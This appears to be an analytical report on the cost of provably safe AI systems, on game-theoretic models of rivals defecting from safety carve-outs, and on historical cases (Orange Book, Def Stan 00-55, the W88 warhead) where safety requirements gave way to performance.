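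AI has changed this very quickly. In 2026, a team of dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that they worked for 11 days with only occasional instructions from one researcher, and produced 13 million lines of Lean. A mathematician had a five-year grant to do the same job, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Two months after the first proof, 1,000 agents running a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, took 30 hours, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). The second run used many more agents, so the computing cost may not have fallen as much as the time.

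The agents produced about six billion tokens of output over the 11-day run. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, that comes to about $240,000, plus the cost of their input. This is roughly what it costs to employ one or two specialists for a year.

The startup Axiom Math has worked on a similar scale. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company's agents turned the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into some 16 million lines of checked code.

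These results don't directly show how much work it would take to verify software. The Fermat agents followed a published proof, whereas someone verifying a program usually has to find the argument, and may discover that the program is wrong. The output is also unwieldy, and Anthropic says most of its proof is not yet in a form that Lean's main library would accept. Still, 20 person-years is no longer a good guide to the effort a proof like seL4's requires. Agents could also repair a proof overnight after each change to the code, which might take a human team months.

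Unproven software has also become faster to write. Mediasat describes a prototype operating system, with drivers, file storage and a windowed interface, that more than 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents wrote in eight days. The agents tested and reviewed the code but did not prove it correct. A developer who insists on proof may still be slower than a rival who doesn't, even if both are many times faster than they were in 2025.

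### What a cheap proof leaves undone

A computer-checked proof is only as reliable as the program that checks it. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* described a bug in Lean that let the security firm "prove" the theorem in a few lines. When a tiny piece of text was requested from an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition returned an empty string, but its compiled code returned the entire text. These results contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Lean's core checker was sound. The "proof" worked only because it also trusted the compiler, which a list of its assumptions would have shown. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days. Anthropic's proof used only the three standard axioms, so it didn't rely on the compiler in this way.

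Making sure that the theorem is the right one is harder. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and Anthropic could compare its version with the one in Lean's library, but other statements are much less simple. When OpenAI announced a proof about Yang-Mills theory, a set of equations in particle physics, five physicists spent about two weeks on it before saying they were satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked that the formal statement matched the real problem, and said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. A team led by Anders Hansen found that OpenAI's checked proof of the Navier-Stokes problem, about the flow of fluids, didn't correspond to the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the checked proof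 does solve the problem. But outside experts took about a month to establish the mismatch.

For a power grid, no amount of care with the mathematics is enough, because a safety proof holds only if the real cables and transformers behave as the model assumes. The chance of an accident is therefore bounded like this:

P(accident) ≤ P(model is wrong) + P(accident, given that the model is right)

A perfect proof brings the last term to zero, but it cannot support a claim that the risk is one in a billion if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model leaves out something dangerous. Reducing that chance requires inspecting equipment and correcting records like the ones Rudin's team found in New York, and AI has not made that work cheaper nearly as fast.

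Uncertainty about the world also reduces performance. Suppose an operator knows only that a line can safely carry somewhere between 90 and 100 megawatts. A provably safe controller has to assume 90, which leaves up to a tenth of the line's capacity unused if the true limit is higher. An unassured controller that guesses well could use most of that extra capacity. Better measurements would narrow this gap, but a more powerful prover wouldn't.

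An assured guard around a stronger model can recover some of the lost performance. If the guard hands control to the assured system in a share q of decisions, the average loss is q × (V(F) − V(A)), where V(F) − V(A) is the frontier system's advantage in those decisions. A guard that steps in 2% of the time loses very little performance in ordinary conditions. But in a contest, an opponent may deliberately create the unusual situations in which the guard steps in.

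### Programmes that aim to build assurable AI

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024, first led by David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The plan was to use frontier AI to help build the world models and proofs, and to test the results on problems such as balancing an electricity grid. Because the stronger model would help prepare the safer one, progress at the frontier could narrow the performance gap between them as well as widen it.

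In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit with about $30 million in initial funding, to develop his "Scientist AI". One intended use is to estimate the chance that another system's proposed action will cause harm, and to block the action if that chance is too high. Such an estimate is weaker than a proof, but it could cover situations that nobody knows how to specify mathematically.

Both plans set out a design and a research agenda, and neither came with measurements against a frontier model. They are reasons to think the gap might shrink, and no basis for a number. Firmer evidence exists for simpler tasks:

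| Type of task | Assurable option | Evidence on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions from structured records | Short rules or scoring systems | Often negligible. Rudin found at most 1% between algorithms on New York's grid data, but newer opaque models may be pulling ahead |
| Images, speech and language | Separate modules that people can inspect | Substantial in the past. Leech and colleagues describe how end-to-end networks overtook modular systems |
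| Small programs with a clear specification | Computer-checked proof | Little loss of speed in seL4. The main cost was labour, which AI is cutting rapidly |
| Control of physical equipment | Proof based on a model of the equipment, or an assured guard | No general figure. The loss depends on safety margins and on how often the guard steps in |
| Open-ended work, including research | Tools under human direction, or a guard such as Scientist AI | Probably large but unmeasured. Sytsma's 3.8 points of annual growth applies to a whole economy and rests on speculative assumptions |

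## When does a rival's stronger system make defection pay?

A performance gap matters in a contest only if it changes who wins. Using a frontier model raises both the chance of winning and the risk of an accident, so defection is worthwhile only when the added chance of winning outweighs the added risk. A two-player example shows exactly when that happens, and published models of technology races add detail.

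### A contest for a prize of 100

Two rivals, such as two air forces or two trading firms, compete for a prize worth V = 100. If both use assured systems, or both use frontier models, each has an even chance of winning. If only one uses a frontier model, its chance rises by g = 0.1, to 60%, and its rival's falls to 40%. Each frontier model in use also adds a chance p = 0.01 of an accident in which each player loses D = 500, so each player's expected loss from one frontier model is pD = 5, whoever runs it.

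A player can expect these payoffs:

| | Rival complies | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player complies | 50 | 35 |
| Player defects | 55 | 40 |

A lone defector gets 60 − 5 = 55 and leaves its rival with 40 − 5 = 35. If both defect, their advantages cancel and the two accident risks add up, so each gets 50 − 10 = 40. In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gains 5 by defecting, whatever the rival does, so both defect, although both would have been better off if both had complied.

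The same comparison works for any values:

- If the rival complies, defecting pays (½ + g)V − pD and complying pays ½V.
- If the rival defects, defecting pays ½V − 2pD and complying pays (½ − g)V − pD.

The difference is gV − pD in both cases. A player therefore gains by defecting when gV > pD, that is, when the extra chance of winning is worth more than the player's own expected loss from accidents. This condition doesn't include damage to the rival or to people outside the contest.

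An assured system doesn't have to match the frontier model to pass this test. With V = 100 and pD = 5, nobody gains by defecting if the assured system lowers the chance of winning by less than 5 percentage points. Defecting also brings no gain if the frontier model's accident chance is above 2%. But players act on what they believe p to be. If a commander thinks the accident chance is one in 1,000 rather than one in 100, the expected gain from defecting rises from 5 to 9.5.

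### Raising the stakes

"High stakes" can refer to a large prize or to large damage, which have opposite effects on the gain from defection. When gV is 10 and pD is 5, the gain is 5. Doubling V alone raises it to 15, while doubling D alone reduces it to zero. If V and D are both ten times larger, the gain rises to 50, so deterring defection takes a penalty of more than 50 instead of more than 5. The competitive objection is therefore strongest where a use offers a much larger prize without a matching increase in the damage to the user itself.

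A penalty deters defection if

chance of detection × penalty > gV − pD

In the original example, the penalty has to exceed 10 to deter defection if the chance of detection is 50%. If the chance falls to 10%, the penalty has to exceed 50, which is all a complying player could expect to win. Early detection can partly replace a penalty. If a defector has an even chance of losing its advantage before the contest, the advantage is worth only 5 on average, just enough to offset the accident risk. Penalties also have to be enforceable against the winner, which may be impossible if that country has just won a war.

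Rivals that meet repeatedly can punish each other by ending their own restraint. Suppose each player complies until it learns that the other has defected, and from then on always defects. Let δ be the discount factor, meaning that a payoff in the next round counts for δ times as much as the same payoff now. It is below 1 because players are impatient and because the rivalry might end. If the rival takes L rounds to find out, a defector gets 55 for L rounds and 40 in every round after that. Averaged over the whole future with the discount factor as weight, this comes to

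55(1 − δ^L) + 40δ^L = 55 − 15δ^L

Complying yields 50 per round, so it is at least as good as defecting when δ^L ≥ 1/3. The general condition is δ^L ≥ (gV − pD)/(gV + pD). Complying remains at least as good for a delay L of up to 10 rounds if the discount factor δ is 0.9, but only one round if δ is 0.5.

| Case | V | D | Gain from defecting | Penalty needed at 10% detection | Longest delay if δ = 0.9 |
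|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 500 | 5 | Over 50 | 10 rounds |
| Both ten times larger | 1,000 | 5,000 | 50 | Over 500 | 10 rounds |
| Prize doubled | 200 | 500 | 15 | Over 150 | 4 rounds |
| Damage doubled | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | None | Any |

Mutual punishment has an advantage over fines here. When the prize and the damage grow together, each side also loses more if its rival ends its restraint, so the tolerable delay stays the same. But the threat depends on later rounds. If one side expects a single decisive contest, δ is close to zero and only an outside penalty could deter it.

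### Hidden capability

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies the effect of delay in a more realistic setting. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance their capabilities. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate below the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities exceed the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

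If that risk is low, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing themselves, and they race. If it is high, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even when its rival is racing. In between, racing and restraint are both stable, and which occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

In one version of the model, a firm can see its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, some time after building it. A firm that secretly races during this lag builds a lead that the rival can never close, because both have the same top speed. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, for intermediate risks, restraint can last only if the lag is no longer than a certain maximum. If the risk is the same at every point above the threshold, their condition has the same form as δ^L ≥ 1/3, meaning that after discounting over the lag, the future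 must still be worth at least a certain fraction of its undiscounted value.

That limit can be very sensitive to risk. With a constant risk and the other values from one of their examples, cutting the disaster rate by a third shortens the longest tolerable lag to about a seventh of its original length. A carve-out may therefore need much faster detection when the players think an accident is somewhat less likely. Faster detection affects whether restraint is possible only in the intermediate range of risk. At low risk the firms race even if they can see everything, and at high risk restraint can survive any lag.

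*Racing to the Precipice*, a well-known 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is less favourable to openness. In its model, several teams each choose once how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the best combination of skill and speed wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how much safety the winner gave up. More teams, more hostility between them and better information about everyone's capabilities could each raise the danger.

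The two results are compatible because the players can respond to the information in different ways. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so a team that learns its rival is close behind can respond only by taking more risk from the start. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond after a rival defects, and the prospect of that response deters defection. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager also found that publishing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in a highly rivalrous race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

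### Laggards and safer technology

Neither side starts ahead in the two-player example, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states with different levels of technical knowledge. In each period, a state can wait and perhaps learn more, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version improves a state's odds of winning, but it also raises the chance of a disaster, which would hurt the rival as well. Enmity measures how bad it is to lose the race, on a scale where a disaster counts as 1.

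A state that is behind gambles on a risky version only when losing would be very bad and its cruder technology has a decent chance of working. The model multiplies enmity by the chance that an attempt with the cruder technology ends the race, and the state gambles if the product is above a threshold. Above the threshold, catching up reduces the danger, because the state can then get the same performance more safely. Below it, the state waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to match a new American weapon, whereas Russia might.

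Their model also shows how making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In the two-player example, if the frontier model's accident chance is 2.5%, the expected loss of 12.5 exceeds the gain of 10, so neither player uses it and there are no accidents. If the accident chance falls to 1.5%, the expected loss falls to 7.5, both players defect, and the total chance of an accident rises to about 3%. Stafford and colleagues found the same pattern in a race with low enmity. Both sides could hold back from using the most powerful version when its disaster chance was above about 20% per attempt, but they always used it when the chance was below about 17%.

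A frontier model with a good but unproven safety record may be a bigger threat to a carve-out than one everyone knows is unreliable. But once a technology is safe enough that both sides use it anyway, further improvements do reduce the danger.

### Subsidies and the price of computing

Governments could try to change these incentives with money. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster rise with the computing it spends on safety and fall as its system becomes more powerful:

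safety = A × (safety computing)^α × (performance)^(−θ)

Performance grows as compute raised to the power β. The exponent θ describes the safety tax, and a high θ means each gain in performance makes the system much harder to keep safe.

Cheaper computing makes identical developers less safe if θ is greater than α/β, and safer if θ is smaller. For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles the computing it uses for safety and for performance. If θ is 2, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by about 29%, because the added performance reduces safety more than the added safety work increases it. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise by about 19%. Whether cheaper computing helps therefore depends on how fast safety work scales, which has to be measured rather than derived from the model.

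A small subsidy to one developer can backfire, because its rival may cut safety to keep up. A large enough subsidy improves safety in the model, because the rival can no longer compete and the favoured developer can be more careful. The two-player example shows a simple version of this effect. A player that already has a 95% chance of winning can gain at most 5 percentage points from using a frontier model, just enough to offset the expected loss from an accident. But this kind of safety depends on one side being almost certain to win, which a rival state is unlikely to accept.

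Subsidising whichever developer cares more about safety isn't reliable either. Jensen and colleagues found that it helps when that developer thinks safety is far harder to achieve than its rival thinks, provided only the winner can cause a disaster. If the two developers' views differ only modestly, the subsidy can do harm. The researchers tested these claims by solving the model for many combinations of values, but did not prove them. The model's subsidies lower the price of all computing, so a payment tied to using an assured system would act more directly. In the two-player example, that payment works like a fine, so it must be worth more than 5 to each player.

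### Three developers and one shared hazard

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much competition speeds up a race between three AI developers. The race runs from the point where AI automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human experts in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Finishing sooner improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, but it also raises the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out the value of all three companies.

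A developer that slows down reduces the total hazard by giving safety research more time. Under a common rule that binds all three developers, another month of delay is worth accepting if it cuts the hazard by more than 0.25 percentage points, the monthly loss from waiting. A racing developer requires a cut of about 8.3 points. It counts only a third of the hazard it creates, which triples the threshold to 0.75 points, and its fear of losing the prize adds another 7.5. The race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe, while the common rule extends it to 69 months and lowers the chance to 6%.

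Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing developers spend half of their computing on capability research, and sets the strength of competition so that this is their best choice. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to produce such a race, but gives no independent evidence that it is that strong.

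Competition's measured role also depends on which change Gan makes first. If he first removes the contest, 91% of the difference in risk between the race and the common rule disappears. If he first makes each developer bear all the harm from the hazard it creates, removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the difference. The two-player example shows why. Without the contest, a player who uses a frontier model loses 5. If the contest remains but each player bears its rival's damage as well as its own, the gain from defecting is 10 − 10 = 0. Either change alone removes the reason to defect, so the one made first accounts for the effect.

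Gan's most useful result for carve-outs is that one developer complying alone brings some of the benefit of a common rule, but most of the benefit requires binding the others too. In the model, if one of the three developers slows to the rule's pace, the others reduce their research from 50% of computing to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the improvement that the common rule would bring.

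Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also lowers the risk, but only partly. When every developer must spend 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5%, racing developers raise their research share to 75%, the most the rule allows. The chance of catastrophe falls to about 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limits speed. As in Stafford and colleagues' model, safer technology encourages the players to take more risk, but here the overall risk still falls.

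### Other kinds of game

Small changes to the example produce a different game, and some of them remove the problem altogether:

| Change to the example | Both comply | Defects alone | Complies alone | Both defect | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 55 | 35 | 40 | Both defect |
| An accident costs the user 1,500 and the rival nothing | 50 | 45 | 40 | 35 | Both comply |
| Getting ahead is worth only 4, but falling behind still costs 10 | 50 | 49 | 35 | 40 | Both comply or both defect |
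| Two frontier models together do twice the expected damage | 50 | 55 | 35 | 30 | One defects and the other complies |
| No contest, but a frontier model is worth 12 to its user | 50 | 57 | 45 | 52 | Both use it and both gain |

When a failure would mostly hurt the user, self-interest can lead the user to respect the carve-out. An air force has good reason to avoid an interceptor that may shoot down its own aircraft. But the user's own loss has to exceed gV/p = 1,000 before complying becomes the better choice. If an accident caused the user a loss of 500 and the rival none, the user would still gain 10 − 5 = 5 by defecting. Stafford and colleagues similarly found that their main results held when a disaster harmed only the state that caused it.

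In the third row of the table, a player wants to comply if it expects its rival to comply, and to defect if it expects its rival to defect. Each would comply without the threat of a penalty if it were confident that the other was complying. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found a race of this kind in a model of two firms that choose between releasing an AI product immediately and testing it first. They attribute the race to the fear of missing out. Inspections would be especially valuable here, because seeing that a rival complies would remove the reason to defect.

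The fourth row is the game of chicken, in which each player wants to be the only one to defect. It might describe two automated forces that could set each other off by mistake. A player that visibly defects first may force the other to comply, which gives each a reason to rush. Choi and colleagues describe a different reason to hold back. When a product is fairly likely to be unsafe, a firm may let its rival release first and learn from the rival's experience. At higher levels of risk, neither firm releases early.

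In the last row, the value isn't positional, as with two hospitals. Each frontier model brings its user a gain of 12 and the two players a combined loss of 10, so both are better off if both use one than if neither does. A carve-out covering this use would have to be justified by harm to others, such as patients, that the two players don't count.

### An experiment with 340 players

All of these models assume that players calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each further round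 had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who went furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

Choosing Unsafe carried a private risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

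From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups, with a negligible difference of 0.03 standard deviations. Before the experiment, the researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90%. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than in the other two. A separate test of how willing each person was to gamble didn't predict their choices in the race.

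The prize may explain why so many players took risks even at 90%. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who does the same ties and earns 59. Playing Unsafe just once wins the whole prize with only a ninth of the maximum risk, for an expected payoff of about 99. Playing Unsafe in every round lowers the expected payoff to about 12, so the rules strongly favored taking a little risk over taking none or a lot.

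The most consistent pattern was that players imitated their opponents. In the simplest analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. In more detailed analyses, the ratio was between 1.8 and 1.9 for players who had themselves just played Safe. In the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, it was only 1.3 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

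The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Among pairs who had both just played Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by 26% in one analysis and 21% in another, and only the first result was statistically significant. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, a lead was estimated to increase those odds. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

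Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition. The players also risked only a few pounds of their own, faced no shared harm and answered to no organisation. The finding that players imitated their rivals is still the most relevant one for a carve-out. The threat of retaliation sustains restraint in a repeated contest, but players who copy what they believe a rival has done will also respond to a false report of defection.

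## When have safety requirements given way to performance?

In the models above, players abandon a safety rule because a rival might get ahead of them. Real safety requirements have sometimes given way for that reason, but also because they were expensive, slow to satisfy or a nuisance in daily work. The four cases here come from computer security, military software, nuclear weapons and submarine warfare. All four are failures, so they don't show how often such rules fail. Other rules, such as those for airliner software, have lasted for decades.

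### Secure computers that hardly anyone bought

In the 1960s, time-sharing allowed many people to use one computer at once. This created a new danger for the US armed forces, because a user without a security clearance might read secret files on the same machine. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes an expert panel that advised the Air Force in 1972. The panel reported that specialists had defeated the security of every system they attacked, and that the resulting inefficiencies cost the Air Force $100 million a year. It recommended building computers around a security kernel, a core of software that checks every request for data and is small enough for engineers to analyse completely.

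The Department of Defense published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover, in August 1983. Manufacturers would build secure computer systems, and a centre within the National Security Agency (NSA) would evaluate them and assign each one a class. A C2 system had to identify its users, record what they did and let them control who could read their files. From class B1 upwards, the system itself had to enforce classification labels, so that a program handling top secret data could not copy it into a file open to people with lower clearances. B2 and B3 required a more rigorous design, and A1, the highest class, required a mathematical proof that the design matched the security policy.

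The proof did not have to cover the code. A higher class that would have required this was planned but dropped as impractical, though seL4's designers later achieved such a proof. Specialists on one project of the time could verify perhaps two to six lines of code a day. At that rate, the 10,000-line kernel of SCOMP, a secure computer made by Honeywell, would have taken one person roughly 8 to 23 years.

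Lipner recalls in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that the people who wrote the Orange Book expected manufacturers to start at C2, quickly add labels and then move to the higher classes as demand grew. By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems, SCOMP and Honeywell's Multics, had completed an evaluation at B2 or above. Of the 76 evaluations the centre completed from 1984 to 1998, only 15 were at B2 or above, and some of those were for new versions of the same product.

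In 1967, Bernard Peters of the NSA guessed that a properly designed core for a shared computer would cost at most about 10% more than a minimally adequate one. Delay turned out to be the bigger problem. Digital Equipment, then a leading computer manufacturer, began planning an A1 system for its VAX machines in 1981 and had a prototype running by 1984, but full field tests started only in late 1989. By then the intended hardware was slow and expensive compared with newer VAX models, and many customers had moved from shared machines to workstations. To save time, the developers had also left out Ethernet, a common way of connecting office computers. Digital cancelled the product in 1990. Lipner, the manager responsible, said the reason was that the market would never repay the cost of updating it, though some of his colleagues thought there were enough buyers.

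Delay is especially damaging in a field that improves quickly. If the computing power available at a given price doubles every two years, a product that spends five years in evaluation goes on sale with 2^(−5/2), or about 18%, of the power of a new rival at the same price. Blacker, a set of security devices for a military network, spent five years in evaluation before it got its A1 rating in 1991. Moving a system to faster hardware could mean repeating much of the evaluation. Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, recalls that his team finished its proofs and shipped a product but never completed the A1 evaluation, because the software was hard to move to newer machines and the NSA did not want to go through the process again. Assurable AI could have the same problem if frontier models keep improving while evaluators work.

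Government buyers caused much of the weak demand for secure systems. They asked for strong security when they invited bids, then waived or weakened the requirement and bought something cheaper and more modern. MacKenzie and Pottinger call this a vicious circle, because low sales raised the price of each secure system, which drove away more buyers. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original SCOMP. When it considered a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% over the lower B3 rating, so the company aimed for B3 and stopped its work on proofs.

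In 1987, a federal committee required agencies to use C2 systems for national security information, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Evaluations increased because manufacturers could meet the requirement with their standard products. But a rating could be a poor guide to security in ordinary use. In 1996, Microsoft Windows NT's C2 rating applied only to computers that were not on a network and had their floppy drives disabled.

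Lipner gives several other reasons for the failure of the higher classes. In an experiment with military email, the Naval Research Laboratory found a system based on classification labels almost unusable. Designers could make such systems practical by exempting trusted programs from the rules, but the exemptions undermined the mathematical guarantee. Commercial customers had little use for the labels. Banks, for example, worried more about unauthorised changes to their records than about people reading them.

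Manufacturers also found the evaluations unpredictable. The evaluators had not written the criteria and often interpreted them in ways that companies did not expect. By the mid-1980s, evaluators were asking for detailed design documents even at C2, where the Orange Book required very few. Meanwhile, the government restricted exports of B3 and A1 operating systems, even to close NATO allies, which further reduced an already small market.

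Commercial competition was therefore a major cause, but neither history suggests that the United States lowered its requirements to keep up with the Soviet Union. The high-assurance systems lost to ordinary American products, and they might have sold poorly even without a delay, because many customers disliked what the systems did. Competition could also reward security. IBM's engineers thought that guaranteeing new files never contained deleted data would slow RACF too much. A competing product, ACF2, included this protection and got a C2 rating, while RACF got only C1.

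It is hard to say how much security the government lost. In the late 1990s, researchers looking for flaws in commercial software showed that evaluated products resisted attack no better than unevaluated ones. But few B3 or A1 systems were ever on sale, so this is weak evidence about what their widespread use would have achieved.

### Britain's requirement for proof

Britain's Ministry of Defence tried to make mathematical proof a condition of its contracts. In May 1989 it issued a draft standard, Def Stan 00-55, for software whose failure could endanger life. Contractors would have to use formal methods, which meant writing the specification in a precise mathematical notation and verifying mathematically that the program met it. The ministry normally preferred international standards, but a defence minister told Parliament that no adequate one existed (Hansard, 1989).

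*The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2020) reports that several defence companies tried to persuade the ministry to withdraw the draft. Amey (2004) recalls in *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully* that industry representatives queued up at the launch of the interim version to say that it would not work and that nobody should even try it. The dispute drew in much of the profession, and Tierney (1991) traces most of it to the requirement for formal methods in *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*. The ministry still issued an interim standard in April 1991 and kept the requirement in the full version, *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (Ministry of Defence, 1997).

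The main burdens of formal methods are training and extra work early in a project, before there is any code to show a customer. The best test of the interim standard was SHOLIS, a system that works out whether a helicopter can safely manoeuvre from a given ship in the current wind and sea. The ministry made the standard mandatory for this project. Amey reports that proof found more errors per hour of work than the usual testing of individual components, and that sea trials and early service revealed no errors. A few problems had appeared late in development. One involved a requirement that the system keep working while someone replaced circuit boards, which the mathematical specification did not cover.

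Amey's employer, Praxis, which built SHOLIS, had unusually well-trained staff, so other firms could reasonably expect higher costs. Checking software after it has been written in the ordinary way is particularly expensive. For the Sizewell B nuclear power station, a team that grew to more than 80 people spent four years and £7 million on partial formal verification of the main safety software, or about £70 for each of 100,000 lines. A later review attributed the high cost largely to translating the specifications into mathematics by hand.

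Amey thinks companies also had worse reasons for resisting. Managers asked their best programmers for advice, and those programmers had little interest in methods that would make their skills less special. Contractors often won work with unrealistically low bids, then raised the price when the customer changed the requirements. This put firms that quoted honestly for careful work at a disadvantage. The competitive pressure here was between suppliers bidding for a contract rather than between armed forces.

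The Ministry of Defence declared Def Stan 00-55 obsolete on 29 April 2005. *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (Jolliffe, 2014) explains that the ministry expected another safety standard, Def Stan 00-56, to provide suppliers with guidance on developing software. Repeated attempts to produce that guidance failed, and 00-55 remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards. The ministry therefore revived 00-55 in the following decade, and the latest edition is *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021).

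Jones and Thomas report that the revived standard recommended civil standards, including IEC 61508. The strictest level of IEC 61508 covers functions that must not fail dangerously more than once in 100 million hours of continuous operation. By the formula in the first section, a tester would need about 34,000 years of failure-free running to support such a claim with 95% confidence. Even at this level, IEC 61508 recommends formal methods but does not require them.

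According to Jones and Thomas, major European companies have repeatedly blocked attempts to make formal methods mandatory. They name no companies and cite no records, and both have long advocated formal methods, so the claim needs better evidence. But Thomas witnessed a similar objection at NATS, Britain's air traffic control company. Before NATS ordered a new system, someone at a meeting warned that if the company gave its regulator formal proofs, the regulator might always expect them. NATS bought the system anyway, and its developers used formal methods successfully. The objection shows why a company that can produce strong evidence may not want to be the first to provide it.

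None of these accounts mentions a fear that a foreign rival would have better software. Cost, scarce skills and reluctance to accept a permanent new burden explain most of the opposition. It is unclear how much that opposition influenced the decision in 2005, sixteen years after the first draft. McDermid's *Evolution of the UK Defence Safety Standards* describes a general review of the ministry's safety standards that drew on industry's experience with them, and the ministry had preferred international standards from the start.

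### Seven warheads or eight

A nuclear warhead contains ordinary explosive, which compresses a core of plutonium to start the nuclear reaction. If the explosive detonates in a fire or a crash, it can scatter plutonium over a wide area even without a nuclear explosion. By the late 1970s, American weapons designers could use an "insensitive" explosive that is much harder to set off by accident. The conventional type can detonate on impact at about 100 miles an hour, the insensitive type only at 1,200 to 1,300. But the insensitive type has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so the warhead has to be larger and heavier.

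In 1983, the US Departments of Energy and Defense agreed to use insensitive explosive in new weapons unless the system's design and operational requirements made the conventional type necessary. The Navy used this exception the same year for the W88, a warhead for its new Trident II submarine missile. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a panel of three physicists led by Sidney Drell set out what the safer explosive would have cost. The Navy could have chosen any one of these sacrifices:

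- a modest reduction in the explosive power of each warhead
- perhaps 10% less range
- seven warheads on each missile instead of eight.

The Navy wanted the full range with all eight warheads. A missile's range determines how much ocean the submarine can hide in while staying within reach of its targets. In open ocean around a single target, that area grows with the square of the range, so cutting the range by 10% would shrink the area by about 19%.

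Officials also judged that the safer explosive would have very little benefit on a submarine, because submarine missiles spend their time at sea or at isolated bases, while bombs on aircraft can burn or crash near a populated airfield. This was a serious argument, and the panel noted that no American nuclear weapon had been in a damaging accident since 1968, when bombers stopped flying routine patrols with nuclear weapons.

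The panel was less confident about what might happen while crews loaded the missiles. To save space, the designers had placed the eight warheads in a ring around the third-stage rocket motor, and had chosen a propellant for that motor that could detonate. If an accident set off the motor, fragments might strike the warheads and detonate their explosive. A safer propellant would have reduced the missile's maximum range by less than 4%. Attaching the warheads after loading the missile would also have removed this danger, but the Navy's standard practice was to attach them first.

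Nobody had good figures for the chance of such an accident, but new three-dimensional computer simulations had shown that the risk of an unintended nuclear explosion was higher for some American warheads than designers had believed. Even without a nuclear explosion, the conventional explosive in one typical warhead could contaminate about 100 square kilometres if it detonated, and the cleanup could cost half a billion dollars or more. The panel urged the government to decide quickly whether to redesign the missile, because a factory shutdown had already interrupted production of the W88.

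Thirty years later, American submarine warheads still contained conventional explosive. The Navy had adopted the exception to fit eight warheads on a missile, but Physics Today's *Take your pick* (2020) reported that each missile by then carried only four or five, which left room for bulkier designs. Drell's panel had predicted in 1990 that arms reductions would have this effect. A replacement called the W93 will probably use insensitive explosive, but the plan in 2020 was for it to enter the arsenal in 2034. One reason for the long wait is that many experts think a warhead with new nuclear components would need a test, and the United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992.

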